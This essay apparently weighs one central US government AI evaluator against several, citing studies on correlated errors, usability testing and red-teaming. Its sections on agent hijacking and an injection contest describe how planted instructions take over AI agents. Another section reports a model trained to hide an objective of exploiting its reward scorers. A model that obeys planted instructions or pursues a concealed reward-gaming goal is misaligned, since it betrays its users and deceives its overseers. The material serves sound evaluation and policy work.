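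Suppose that half of all scrubber faults involve unusual documents and half involve hidden instructions that trick the scrubber into leaking names. A large automated test misses 5% of the document faults and 35% of the instruction faults, while a red team misses 35% of the document faults and 5% of the instruction faults. Each misses 20% of faults overall. Both miss the same fault 1.75% of the time (0.35 × 0.05) for either kind, less than half the 4% expected if their overall misses were independent. Two separately built automated tests that both had the first test's miss rates would both miss 6.25% of faults.

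The variance in Eckhardt and Lee's formula can't be negative. When the two methods differ, a covariance replaces it, which measures how closely the difficulty of finding each fault with one method tracks the difficulty of finding it with the other. This covariance is negative when faults that are hard to find with one method tend to be easy to find with the other.

Littlewood and colleagues applied the theory to finding faults instead of writing programs, which brings it much closer to evaluation. Their data came from an experiment with students who looked for planted faults in two simulated railway signalling programs, each with eight faults. Twenty-seven students read the code and 36 tested how the program behaved. One fault escaped 94% of the testers but only 15% of the code readers, and another escaped 81% of the readers but only 28% of the testers. From such results, Littlewood and colleagues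 calculated how many faults different pairs would leave behind:

| Share of faults that both people miss | First program | Second program |
|---|---|---|
| Two code readers | 23.5% | 25.3% |
| Two testers | 28.2% | 32.9% |
| One reader and one tester | 19.9% | 17.9% |
| One reader and one tester, if independent | 19.4% | 21.7% |

On the first program, the mixed pair does very slightly worse than independence predicts, but it still beats both matched pairs. On the second, it does better than independence predicts. Performance for each pair is calculated from individual results, and there were only 16 planted faults, so the exact figures would probably not carry over to AI systems. But the paper also proves that if two rounds of one method would be as good as two rounds of another, one round of each is better than two rounds of either. When one method is much stronger, repeating it can still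 be the better choice.

### How often AI models err together

Two agencies with different staff may still rely on AI graders that make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Random choice among the three wrong options would have produced 33%. On another set of questions, most of which had ten options, pairs from a group of 349 models agreed on 42% of their shared errors, compared with about 13% for random choice.

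Models from the same company tended to agree more, as did more accurate models, even those from different companies. If this still holds for current models, agencies that each pick the best grader on the market will end up with graders that make similar mistakes.

The 60% is how often two models gave the same wrong answer when Kim and colleagues looked only at questions both had got wrong. It therefore doesn't measure the chance that a second evaluator misses what the first one missed. It is more relevant to whether anybody notices the error, because two graders giving the same wrong answer look like confirmation, whereas different wrong answers would at least reveal a problem.

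Kim and colleagues also used one model's answers as the answer key for grading other models. This gave weaker models too much credit, because the key counted a wrong answer as right whenever the grading model had made the same mistake. Models better than the grader got too little credit. An evaluator that uses last year's model to grade this year's could underrate the newer models in the same way.

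In a simulated job market, 20 firms each ranked applicants with a randomly chosen model and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with an expected 0.3% if the firms had ranked people at random. Some of the rejected applicants were presumably poor matches for the job, so shared error can't account for the whole difference.

Kohli's nine judges are closer to a panel of evaluators, and they were equivalent to about two independent judges. On the main set of questions, a majority vote of nine independent judges with the same individual ability would have been about 94% accurate, but the real panel's was 72% accurate. Even when all nine agreed, they were right only 91% of the time. The result held up when Kohli reworded the instructions and had the judges reason step by step. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes recovered at most 11% of the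 lost accuracy, even when the correct answers were available.

On two other sets of questions, the best single judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. But a panel whose judges make correlated mistakes can still be useful. The 21 judges in *SynthAVE* were equivalent to only 2.6 independent votes, but together they did better than any one of them.

Kohli's published error rates and correlation imply that a second judge would be right on about 40% of the questions that the first got wrong. The comparable figure for Knight and Leveson's programs was 98%. Much of the difference probably comes from the task. The programs rarely failed, while many of Kohli's questions divided human readers, so a judge could be "wrong" merely by siding with a large minority. Still, the AI figures are so much worse that they are a reason for caution about taking comfort from the old software experiments.

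*The Oracle's Fingerprint* cites earlier work in which human forecasters' errors typically had correlations of 0.1 to 0.3, far below the models' 0.74 to 0.82. Surprising events mislead human forecasters too, so such events can't fully explain why the models' correlations are higher. But the human figures come from other studies, and the models tested, GPT-4o and its contemporaries, are now old.

### Similar models or hard questions

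*The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, which shares an author with Kim and colleagues' paper, reanalyzes the same two collections of multiple-choice answers with a different baseline for how much agreement to expect. Kim and colleagues' baseline treated all the wrong options as equally likely to be chosen. The newer one gives each question and answer option its own difficulty. Much of the apparent excess correlation then disappears, and some of it becomes slightly negative. On this view, the models fail together mainly because some questions are hard, as Eckhardt and Lee's programmers did.

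However, the difficulty estimates come from the models' own answers, so the method labels a question hard if every model in the comparison gets it wrong. When the analysis included only OpenAI's models, they seemed almost independent of each other. The correlation among them became visible as the researchers added other companies' models, because some questions that had looked hard in general turned out to be hard mainly for OpenAI's models. The paper also proves that, for any pattern of joint errors, some flexible enough baseline makes the errors look independent. The researchers do not claim to know which explanation is correct for these models.

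Kohli found that disagreement among human readers explained little of the judges' shortfall. That finding is compatible with an explanation based on hard questions, because a question can be easy for people and hard for every current model.

The choice of baseline affects what a government should do about faults that get past both evaluators, but not how many there are. In the scrubber example, the figure is 13% whether one blames hard faults or similar evaluators. If a fault is hard for AI models to find but easy for people, the government should pay a person to look for it. If it is hard for everyone, another evaluator of any existing kind will add little, and the money may be better spent on inventing a new test.

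### Twenty agencies with one test

Suppose 20 agencies each set up an evaluation office with its own director and budget, but all of them buy the same typed test documents. All 20 offices will miss the handwriting fault, so comparing their reports won't reveal it. Similarly, Knight and Leveson's tests could not have revealed a fault present in all 27 programs and in the reference program.

A flaw in a shared test is like an error in a specification, because it can mislead everyone who works from it. Knight and Leveson took great care to remove such errors before the students began, and the programs still failed on some of the same inputs. Agencies that share a test would miss the faults that are hard for everyone to find, and would also share any blind spots in the test.

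The same thing can happen if all 20 offices hire the same contractor. Scale AI has offered to build tests in any field the government cares about. This would give agencies tests they might never write themselves, but one company's staff would write them all. Offices that share an AI grader can also make the same mistake, even if their tests are different. An office might test the scrubber on pages it wrote by hand, but if the grader can't read handwriting, the office will still report that no names leaked.

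Agencies do have one natural source of diversity, their different areas of knowledge. Zietsman (2026) planted a bug in each of five short programs, each breaking a specialist rule from a field such as aviation or medical coding. Four AI reviewers from three model families examined each program five times. Only Google's Gemini noticed that the aviation program had swapped the fuel reserves for jet and piston aircraft. None of the four ever noticed that the medical coding program accepted a code for an injury's external cause as the main diagnosis. Tests that spelled out the rules caught all five bugs.

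The comparison overstates how well the written tests work, because their author knew where the bugs were. But it suggests that using a different model can expose some shared blind spots and not others. A benefits office's own test for omitted facts would add diversity even if the office bought everything else from the same supplier as other agencies.

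## How much more several red teams find than one

Using several different evaluators is worthwhile only if together they find more faults than one would. The obvious way to test this is to give several red teams the same AI system, access and time, then compare the faults they find. Published AI tests come close, but they usually vary something besides the team. Usability researchers, who look for features of a program that confuse its users, have run much better controlled experiments.

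### The curve from usability testing

Nielsen and Landauer (1993), in *A Mathematical Model of the Finding of Usability Problems*, drew together 11 studies. In five of them, volunteers tried out a program while an experimenter watched. In the other six, evaluators inspected the program themselves. If a program has N problems and one evaluator has a chance λ (lambda) of finding the average problem, then i evaluators should between them find

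N(1 − (1 − λ)ⁱ)

because (1 − λ)ⁱ is the chance that all of them miss it. In these studies λ averaged 0.31, so one evaluator would find 31% of the problems, two would find 52% and five would find 84%. For a medium-sized project, Nielsen and Landauer estimated that four evaluators gave the most benefit for the money and that as many as 16 would still be worth their cost.

These figures are a weaker argument for several red teams than they seem, because λ ranged from 0.12 to 0.58. The lowest value came from a suite of office programs, where five users would reveal only 47% of the problems. Fifteen users revealed 145 problems in that suite, and 76 of those were each found by only one user, so more users would probably have revealed more. A general-purpose AI model has at least as much to search as an office suite, so its λ may well be low too.

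The formula is also too optimistic when some problems are much harder to find than others, for the same reason that separately written programs fail together. Suppose each evaluator has a 60% chance of finding each problem in one half of the list and a 2% chance in the other half. The average is still 31%, but five evaluators would find only 54% of the problems, because they would miss nearly all the hard ones. Nielsen and Landauer's curves did tend to underestimate the total number of problems slightly, which could lead people to stop looking too soon.

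One of the 11 studies shows how much the results depend on who the inspectors are. Three groups of people inspected the same telephone banking system, which had 16 known problems. The last column comes from the curve that Nielsen and Landauer fitted to each group's results.

| Evaluators | Average share found by one person | Problems that five people would find |
|---|---|---|
| No usability training | 22% | about 8 |
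| Usability specialists | 41% | about 15 |
| Specialists in both usability and telephone systems | 60% | about 16 |

One person from the last group found nine or ten problems on average, more than five untrained people would have found together.

### Why professionals report different problems

Usability professionals disagree widely about which problems a system has, and researchers call this the evaluator effect. *The evaluator effect* (2003), a review by Hertzum and Jacobsen, covers eleven studies in which several people evaluated the same system with the same method. Average agreement between any two evaluators ranged from 5% to 65% across the studies. Both novices and experienced evaluators disagreed, about severe problems as well as cosmetic ones.

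Evaluators may show low agreement only because each of them missed many problems, even if their perspectives were the same. For example, if two evaluators with identical skills each find a random 31% of the problems, both will find only about 18% of the problems that at least one of them finds.

Some of the studies gave every evaluator the same recordings, so the disagreement can't be due to their having watched different sessions. Jacobsen, Hertzum and John, in *The evaluator effect in usability studies*, had four evaluators analyse the same four videotaped sessions. Together they detected 93 problems. All four detected 20% of these, while 46% were each detected by only one evaluator. Hertzum, Molich and Jacobsen (2014), in *What you get is what you see*, asked 19 experienced professionals in two groups to analyse recordings. On average, each person reported about a third of the problems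 their group found. For problems that someone rated critical or serious, the share rose to 50% in one group and 40% in the other.

Those professionals also disagreed about how serious the problems were. Of the problems that more than one person reported, 24% in the first group and 30% in the second were rated critical by one person and minor by another.

Whole teams show the same pattern. In *Heuristic Evaluation of User Interfaces versus Usability Testing*, Lauesen and Musgrove (2005) analysed reports by 17 leading usability teams on a New York hotel's booking website. They merged about 600 entries into 145 distinct problems. No problem appeared in all 17 reports, and 54 appeared in only one.

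These results are not enough to conclude that a government with one red team misses most of what 17 would find, because the count depends on when two differently worded complaints are treated as the same problem. Another count of the same reports, which merged fewer complaints, found 340 problems, 60% of which were each reported by only one team. The organisers also told each team to report no more than 50 problems. Seven teams reported 49 or 50, so they may have left out others they noticed.

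Eight of the teams inspected the website and nine watched users try it, but Lauesen and Musgrove found no significant difference in what the two groups detected. In the railway-signalling experiment, though, code readers and testers tended to miss different faults. A government therefore can't assume that two differently named methods will find different faults.

### Different ground or noisy verdicts

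Two red teams may produce different reports because they searched in different places, as when one tests the document scrubber on typed pages and the other tests it on handwriting. Their reports can also differ because of chance or inconsistent judgement. This variation is **noise**, and it would appear even if one team ran the same test twice.

A second team is much more useful when the first lacks the material to trigger a fault than when it misses the fault by chance. Suppose a fault shows up in half of all attempts to trigger it. Two teams that try once each have a three in four chance of finding it, the same as one team that tries twice. But a team that has only typed pages can try a thousand times and never see a fault that appears only with handwriting.

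A well-known experiment measured the noise in peer review. In 2021 the organisers of NeurIPS, a large AI research conference, sent 882 submissions to two independent committees. Beygelzimer and colleagues reported that the committees reached opposite decisions on 23% of the papers, and that about half of the list of accepted papers would have changed if the conference had run the review again. Two committees accepting the same share of papers at random would have disagreed on about 35%, so the reviewers did better than chance, but not by a wide margin.

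Both committees read the same papers and applied the same criteria. Reviewers with different specialities presumably noticed some different flaws, but *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026) cites the experiment as evidence of a lot of noise. A third committee would have accepted a different set of papers, but might not have found any new kind of flaw.

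Evaluators can agree with one another and still be wrong. Baumann and colleagues compared scores for conference papers and found that AI reviewers' scores had a correlation of 0.49 with one another but only 0.15 with human reviewers' scores. A government that chose evaluators because they agreed might end up with several that shared a blind spot.

Having each team repeat some of its own work helps separate noise from real differences between teams. If a team disagrees with its own earlier results as much as it disagrees with another team's, the second team has probably not covered anything new. UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* reports that human red-teamers usually test each scenario only once. That leaves no repeat results to compare. The institute still saw great value in having many groups approach the same risks from different angles.

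### Joint tests by government institutes

An international network of government AI institutes ran three joint testing exercises between November 2024 and July 2025 and has published the results. The third exercise measured some of this noise. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that UK AISI, the EU AI Office and Australia's institute gave two AI agents hacking tasks from two public benchmarks. The institutes started with the same settings and ran every task ten times.

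On a benchmark of 79 tasks, one agent solved 45 tasks on some attempts but not others, and a second agent did the same with 39. If two institutes had each run these tasks once, they could easily have reported different abilities for the same agent, and a reader might have attributed the difference to the institutes' methods. Most of the reduction in uncertainty from repeating the tasks came from the first five attempts.

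The institutes then changed one setting at a time. Neither rewording the agents' instructions nor removing one of their tools significantly changed their success. The choice of benchmark mattered far more than anything else. This result covers only two agents, but it suggests evaluators who adjust the settings of a shared test will learn less from one another than evaluators who bring different tests.

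In the part of the exercise on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, human annotators sometimes disagreed about whether the same record of an agent's actions showed harm. AI judges differed from the human annotators in 15% to 41% of cases, depending on the judge and the language. An extra evaluator would not resolve a dispute over whether an agent may send a patient's details to a doctor without removing the name, because the institutes first have to agree on what counts as a fault.

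These exercises provide much less evidence about whether ten institutes find more than one does. Seah and colleagues describe their aim as improving test methods rather than measuring the models. The work was also shared less widely than the list of participants suggests. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) reviewed every institute's documented role in all three exercises and found that the institutes leading each exercise also ran the models and built the tools for analysing them. In the second exercise, which produced *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), Singapore ran the tests for all ten languages on its own platform.

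Some institutes did more of their own testing. Australia ran independent tests in the second and third exercises, and France and South Korea tried variations in the third. Kenya wrote ten new fraud tasks, including ones on phishing and impersonation, though the lead institute ran them. Adan and colleagues point out that this brought regional risks into the evaluation. In a small way, Kenya broadened what was tested without a second complete evaluation.

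### New attacks on an old test

The best-known red-teaming result from CAISI, the US institute, concerns agent hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions in an email, file or web page that an AI agent will read. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, which CAISI first published in January 2025 under its earlier name, describes a new test of an agent built on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The institute ran the test using AgentDojo, a public set of simulated workplaces with ready-made attacks.

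The strongest ready-made attack succeeded 11% of the time. Red-teamers from the US institute and UK AISI then developed new attacks aimed at this model, using a random sample of the tasks in one simulated workplace. When they tried the new attacks on tasks they had set aside, the strongest succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in the other three workplaces. An agency that knew only the first figure would have thought the agent far safer than it was.

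The 11% figure came from a fixed list of attacks that nobody had adapted to the model, and the 81% figure came from a single joint team that did adapt its attacks. The increase therefore doesn't show how much more two red teams find than one. Having people from two institutes may have helped, but either institute might have done as well alone. The experiment is good evidence that fresh effort against each new system helps, and a central evaluator can supply that effort.

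CAISI also measured the effect of repeating attacks. It tried each attack 25 times on five harmful tasks, and the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. If every attack had worked 57% of the time, practically all of them would have succeeded at least once in 25 tries. Some must have had almost no chance of working, so repetition alone could not replace new ideas for attacks.

### Four teams looking for a hidden objective

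The nearest thing to a controlled comparison of AI red teams is a game that Anthropic organised in 2025. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues describe it in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*. The researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden objective, which was to get high ratings from the automated scorers used in AI training, even by exploiting the scorers' known errors. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing the objective.

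Three of the teams found it. They could examine the model's internals and training data as well as talk to it. The fourth team, which could only send the model messages and read its replies, failed.

Better access is the natural explanation, but only one team had restricted access, so its failure might also reflect less skill or bad luck. The other three teams may also have been lucky, since if each had only an even chance of success, all three would still succeed one time in eight. The game also involved one model with one planted objective, whereas a real evaluator doesn't know whether there is anything to find.

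For a government deciding how many teams to hire, the three successes overlap because all three teams found the same objective. The second and third teams confirmed the finding and provided insurance against the first team's failure, but did not add a second discovery. *AuditBench* (2026) has since used models with hidden behaviours to evaluate auditing techniques, which should help a government decide how to equip a team.

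### Tests that two companies exchanged

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models and published the results. Both companies relaxed some of their usual safeguards for the tests. OpenAI found that Anthropic's models declined to answer as many as 70% of the questions in a test of whether models invent facts, while its own reasoning models answered more often and made more mistakes. Anthropic found that OpenAI's general-purpose models GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 helped with simulated misuse more readily than its own models did.

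Each company brought tests that the other had not designed, so the exchange is a better example than the government exercises of evaluators testing for different things. Both companies also saw how their own models compared. But neither set out to count the faults that the other had missed, and each could report only what its own tests covered.

The companies are also rivals that hire from the same small group of specialists. Rivalry gives each a reason to examine the other's product closely, but similar training may lead their staff to look for problems in similar places.

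### Hundreds of attackers

Public contests offer far more attackers than any government could employ. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-week contest with $40,000 in prizes, in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 models. They succeeded 8,648 times and hijacked every model at least once. Gemini 2.5 Pro was hijacked in all 37 scenarios in the main part of the contest, and Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, was hijacked in 13.

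The number of successful attacks rose roughly in line with the number of attempts, with no sign of the levelling-off in Nielsen and Landauer's curve. But the contest counted successful attacks rather than distinct weaknesses, and some of the attacks were nearly identical, so the steady rise doesn't by itself justify adding attackers indefinitely. When Dziemian and colleagues grouped a sample of the successes by wording, the largest group contained 63 attacks that differed only slightly and worked in 21 scenarios and against nine models.

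One person contributed all 63. Three of the next four groups also came from one person each, while nine people contributed to the other. A few skilled participants had a disproportionate influence on the contest's results.

This is a better argument for a crowd than the total number of successes. A team of ten people drawn at random from the 464 would have had about a 2% chance of including the person who found the most widely applicable attack. But once a contest has identified such people, a government can hire them, so a crowd can be used to find a strong team as well as to replace one.

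Attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time on the other models, while attacks that had beaten the weakest models rarely worked on the strongest. An evaluator with limited time may therefore learn more by attacking one resistant model than several weak ones.

Most models faced between 130 and 160 attackers, and Dziemian and colleagues found no clear relation between the number of attackers and the success rate. That range is too narrow to show whether 150 attackers find more than five do. UK AISI and CAISI have the full data, so either could test this without running another contest, by drawing random groups of five, ten or fifty participants and counting how many scenarios each group had broken.

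Even 464 attackers shared some limits, because the organisers chose the scenarios, the harmful action to aim for in each and the way success was scored. Nobody could win by discovering a kind of fault the organisers hadn't thought of. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes an earlier contest on the same platform that covered a wider range of harms, including misinformation and malicious code, but its organisers also decided what counted as success.

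CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* presents contests as a way to keep up with adaptive attackers, which fixed tests cannot do. CAISI helped plan the analysis and intended to use the data in its own evaluations. The AI developer Reflection reports in its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) that the contest ran several more times up to August 2026, with CAISSI and UK AISI among the partners. A central evaluator can thus use hundreds of outside attackers and still keep its central role.

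### More teams or a better-equipped one

None of the AI results isolates the effect of the number of teams. The hijacking retest changed the attacks, the auditing game changed the access, and the company exchange changed the tests. Where the evidence suggests a cause, it is more often skill, effort or access than the number of teams.

A simple calculation shows when each matters. Suppose 30% of a model's faults are visible only to people who can examine its internals or training data. The table gives the share of all faults found by a team that catches 60% of the faults within its reach, and by a stronger team that catches 90%. It assumes that two teams miss faults independently within their reach, which overstates how much a second team adds.

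| | Each team catches 60% within reach | Each team catches 90% within reach |
|---|---|---|
| One team without inside access | 42% | 63% |
| Two teams without inside access | 59% | 69% |
| One team with inside access | 60% | 90% |
| Two teams with inside access | 84% | 99% |

A second team would help the weaker team about as much as inside access would. The stronger team already catches most of the faults it can reach without access, so access would help it over four times as much as a second team would. Without inside access, no number of teams could find more than 70% of the faults. If only 10% of the faults required inside access to find, the weaker team would gain much more from a second team than from access.

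A government that already has one red team can start with the cheaper remedies. It can have the team repeat some tests, give it more time and negotiate better access. If the team then keeps finding the same faults, the government can pay for a second team with different tests.

Sometimes, though, another institution has access that it can't easily share. The benefits office has thousands of real letters from claimants and staff who know which details affect a payment. Privacy rules may keep those letters from CAISSI, and removing the personal details might also remove facts that affect the payment, such as a claimant's partner having moved out. The easiest way to test a model on the real letters may be to let the office do it, even if its staff are much weaker red-teamers than CAISSI's.

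## What a single evaluator does better

The benefits office can test a model on its own letters only if someone there knows how to run the test. Recent audits suggest that federal agencies have few such people, and the case for a central evaluator starts with that shortage.

### Too few people who can test AI

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) covers 13 AI purchases by GSA and the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and Veterans Affairs (VA). Officials from these four agencies and from the Commerce Department said they had too little access to specialists such as data scientists. All five agencies also had trouble deciding how to test AI products. At the VA, a team buying software to help assess veterans' benefit claims struggled to set criteria for choosing a vendor because it lacked technical experts. Thirteen purchases can't represent the whole government, but GAO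 picked Defense and Homeland Security partly for their relative experience in buying AI, and agencies with less experience are unlikely to find testing easier.

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), which collects federal taxes, listed 126 uses of AI in June 2025, up from 10 in August 2022. During the staff cuts of 2025, one of its research groups lost 63 employees who worked on AI full- or part-time, according to GAO's *IRS Actions Needed to Address Skills Gaps, Information Quality, and Strategic Management* (2026). IRS officials had not worked out which AI skills the agency now needed. Some of the 63 probably never tested AI, but the agency now has fewer people who understand it, even though it has more AI to check.

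The Department of Agriculture's inspector general found that 73 of the department's 82 AI uses in operation had started without the security authorisation that its own rules require (USDA OIG, *Cybersecurity of Artificial Intelligence Technology at USDA*, 2026). The inspectors also picked eight potentially high-impact uses and found that officials had not done or documented the required reviews. They blamed a process that put adopting AI ahead of securing it, so a shortage of staff may not be the main reason. A central evaluator can't help an agency that never checks whether a product has passed its evaluation.

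If the government assigns one specialist to each of 24 agencies, each specialist has to cover chemistry, hacking and statistics, and may see only two or three products a year. In a single team, the 24 can each work on what they know best. Someone who finds that the first scrubber leaves in handwritten names will also know to check the second for the same fault. The telephone banking study suggests how much the right expertise can matter.

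Recruiting for a central team is presumably also easier, since few people who could work at a leading AI company would want to be the only tester at a small agency. Even so, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told a House hearing in July 2026 that testing experts are especially hard to hire because private companies pay them more. He wants an organisation that can bring in talented people for "tours of duty", according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*.

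### Paying for one test instead of many

CAISI received $10 million in each fiscal year from 2024 to 2026. The Associated Press puts this at about one-eighth of UK AISI's annual budget. Transformer also counts half of a $10 million loan from a government technology fund, which brings CAISI's 2026 funding to about $15 million. On that count, UK AISI has almost six times the funding and more than three times the staff.

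Ten million dollars divided among 24 agencies comes to about $417,000 each, which might pay for two specialists and leave little for computing. Spent at CAISI alone, it has paid for more than 40 evaluations, including some of advanced unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* (May 2026). MeriTalk reported that CAISI announced its first testing agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024. If CAISI did all the evaluations after that, it has averaged about two a month. The count doesn't show how many faults the evaluations found.

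Centralising also avoids duplicate work. If 24 agencies each test the same five scrubbers, they run 120 tests where a central evaluator would run five. Most agencies that reused FedRAMP's security reviews reported savings of this kind. Vendors save too, because they set up access and answer questions for one tester instead of 24. A large company can absorb the cost of dealing with every agency separately, but a small one may decide not to sell to the government.

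Not all of the 120 tests would be duplicates, however. NIST officials told GAO that well-defined, universal tests of AI don't exist yet because AI services are so varied and complex. The Department of Labor and a benefits office may use the same model for different jobs, and each needs to know how well the model does its own job. Both would also want to know if the model had a backdoor, so a central evaluator saves them money on that test, but much less on tests that only one of them needs.

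Several members of Congress want to give CAISSI more money. A bill that the House science committee approved unanimously in June 2026 would provide $20 million a year. The draft Great American AI Act would authorise $100 million a year for fiscal years 2027 to 2029, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman behind both proposals, offered an amendment to raise the first bill's figure to $100 million but withdrew it, saying that nobody could yet know exactly what the center would need. Transformer's sources said he withdrew it because a House rule prevented any figure above $20 million.

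A budget of $100 million would weaken one argument for a single evaluator. The government could fund two, each with five times what CAISI now gets from Congress, provided they could find the staff.

### What developers will share

If a model refuses to help build a weapon, evaluators can't tell whether it lacks the knowledge or its safeguards blocked the answer, and an attacker may later find a way past the refusal. Developers therefore often give CAISI versions with reduced safeguards or none, according to NIST.

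A thief would want such a version, and every additional body that holds a copy is another place it could leak from. If each holder had a 2% chance per year of losing control of its copy, the chance of at least one leak would be 2% with one holder and about 38% with 24. The 2% is invented, but a developer would have reason to prefer a single recipient whatever the exact number. A single evaluator would also require less legal work. CAISI has agreements with all five major American developers of frontier models, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. If 24 agencies each wanted the same access, they would need 120 agreements.

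Some tests also depend on classified information. A tester who knows how a particular weapon works may recognise a dangerous answer that looks like ordinary chemistry to anyone else. CAISI's agreements allow testing in classified settings. CAISI also convenes the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of experts from several agencies who work on the national-security risks of AI. Evaluators from across the government may take part in CAISI's tests, and they regularly give feedback through the taskforce. CAISI can therefore draw on knowledge that its own staff may lack, while each developer still deals with one body.

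But developers can work with more than one evaluator. Microsoft announced a similar agreement with UK AISI, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin to review AI models from Google, Microsoft, xAI*. OpenAI and Anthropic have published vulnerabilities that UK AISI found in their models. The need for access is a strong reason not to give 24 red teams a model without safeguards, but a weak reason not to have two evaluators.

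### Scores that officials can compare

If the Department of Labor reports that one scrubber removed 96% of names and the VA reports that another removed 92%, a third agency can't tell which scrubber is better, because the VA may have used harder documents. When one body runs the same documents through both scrubbers, any difference in the scores comes from the scrubbers or from chance.

NIST's AI Technology Evaluation programme makes this kind of comparison possible by grading models on data that only NIST provides (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). Officials can also compare successive versions of one product. GSA staff told GAO that they run the leading models on USAi through a set of performance tests and track the results over time. They want to know whether a new version justifies its often much higher price. If they wrote a new test for each version, they couldn't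 tell an improvement in the model from a change in the test.

However, consistent tests also repeat their errors. If faint scans lower every scrubber's score by five points, the ranking is still right. But if the test documents are all typed, a scrubber that can read handwriting gets no credit for it, and the ranking may put a worse product first. Officials may trust that ranking more because it stays the same every year.

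### A correction that reaches everyone

Once a central evaluator learns about the handwriting problem, it can add handwritten pages to its test, rerun all five scrubbers and send the new results to every agency. With 24 separate evaluators, the one that finds the problem has to tell the other 23. GAO found that the four agencies whose purchases it examined had no policy requiring staff to record what they learned from buying AI.

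The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) used a model to assess damage to buildings from aerial images. FEMA officials noticed that the model had trouble telling types of dwelling apart, and they expected more errors in regions unlike those in its training images. They gave the vendor feedback but kept no record of it. FEMA continued with the vendor for another 12 months and has since retired the tool.

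The VA dropped a system that looked for signs of suicidal thoughts in veterans' survey responses, because it didn't improve on existing tools enough to justify the extra cost. Staff recorded no lessons from it, even though the department had several other AI projects on suicide prevention. Officials at all the agencies in the audit said they had been left to work out on their own how to buy AI.

A central evaluator would still need to know which agencies use a faulty product. The Department of Agriculture compiles its list of AI uses from what staff report once a year, and the department's inspector general could not confirm that the list was accurate or complete. GAO reported that the IRS had omitted several tools that help build criminal cases from its list. An agency that doesn't know it uses a product may not act on a warning about it, even if the evaluator warns every agency.

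### One body to answer for the result

With one evaluator, Congress knows whom to question. In August 2026, members started asking why CAISSI had stopped publishing its findings on particular systems, according to the Associated Press. If 24 agencies had each stopped publishing at different times, fewer people might have noticed, and no single official could have explained why.

Responsibility can be unclear even within one department. The VA gives its staff two general-purpose chat tools that they may use with patients' information. The VA inspector general's *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026) found that two teams had coordinated the department's AI work in health care without a formal agreement about who governed what. Nobody centrally evaluated the prompts that clinicians used or the answers they got. VA leaders compared the tools to search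 engines and emphasised that each user was responsible for using them properly.

CAISI has not been a good model of accountability so far. Its first director of 2026 lasted four days, the next lasted a few months, and the head of NIST is now filling in. According to CNA, Commerce Secretary Lutnick had invited two White House officials to help manage CAISI. CAISI seems to have tested at least one of Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models only days before the government blocked them, but Transformer reports that its evaluations had little influence on what happened.

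Obernolte wants a law that gives CAISSI a "long-term mission", so that each new administration doesn't set up its own agency, according to MeriTalk. A law could settle who runs the center and what it must publish. Unless it also gave the center a say in which products agencies may use, the center would be answerable for its test results but not for the decisions that followed.

### One strong evaluator or two weaker ones

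Suppose one evaluator with the whole budget misses 15% of faults, while two evaluators with half the budget each miss 30%. By the formula for correlated misses, the two both miss a fault with probability 0.09 + 0.21ρ, where ρ is the correlation between their misses. At a correlation of 0.2, both miss 13.2% of faults, so the pair does better. At 0.5, both miss 19.5%, so the single evaluator does better. The two arrangements are equally good at a correlation of about 0.29.

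Out of 100 faults, the first half of the budget leaves 30 undiscovered. If the same evaluator gets the second half, it finds another 15. A separate evaluator is the better choice only if it would find more than 15 of the 30 that the first one missed.

Kohli's AI judges would fall short of this standard, at about 40%, while Knight and Leveson's programs would easily meet it, at 98%. Neither experiment involved red teams, whose share could be above or below half.

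The result also depends on how much worse an evaluator gets when it loses half its budget. In every row of this table, the single evaluator still misses 15%.

| Miss rate of each half-budget evaluator | The pair is better if the correlation is below | Share of the first one's misses that the second must catch |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.69 | 25% |
| 25% | 0.47 | 40% |
| 30% | 0.29 | 50% |
| 35% | 0.12 | 57% |
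| 38.7% | 0 | 61% |

In the last row, every hour of work has the same chance of finding a fault, whoever does the work. If the full budget leaves 15% of faults undiscovered, half of it leaves √0.15, or about 38.7%. Two evaluators with half the budget each, whose misses are independent, would then both miss 0.387², or 15%, of the faults. Splitting the budget therefore gains nothing, and if their misses are positively correlated, it leaves more faults undiscovered. In the higher rows, a single team's later hours are less productive than its earlier ones, perhaps because it has run out of ideas, and a new team would find more in the same time.

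A single evaluator can spend more of the same total budget on testing because it pays fixed costs only once. If any evaluator needs $2 million a year for secure rooms, management and legal work, one with a budget of $10 million has $8 million left for testing, while two with $5 million each have $6 million left between them. Each of the two would probably miss more faults because of these fixed costs.

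These figures assume that agencies act on a finding from either evaluator. If agencies wait until both evaluators report a fault, the pair lets through every fault that at least one of them misses, which is 46.8% of faults at a correlation of 0.2 and at least 30% at any correlation. If instead each evaluator advises half the agencies and does not share its findings with the rest, the average agency is exposed to 30% of faults at any correlation. The single evaluator is better in both cases. The calculation also assumes that both evaluators have the same access and that all faults are equally harmful, and it ignores false alarms.

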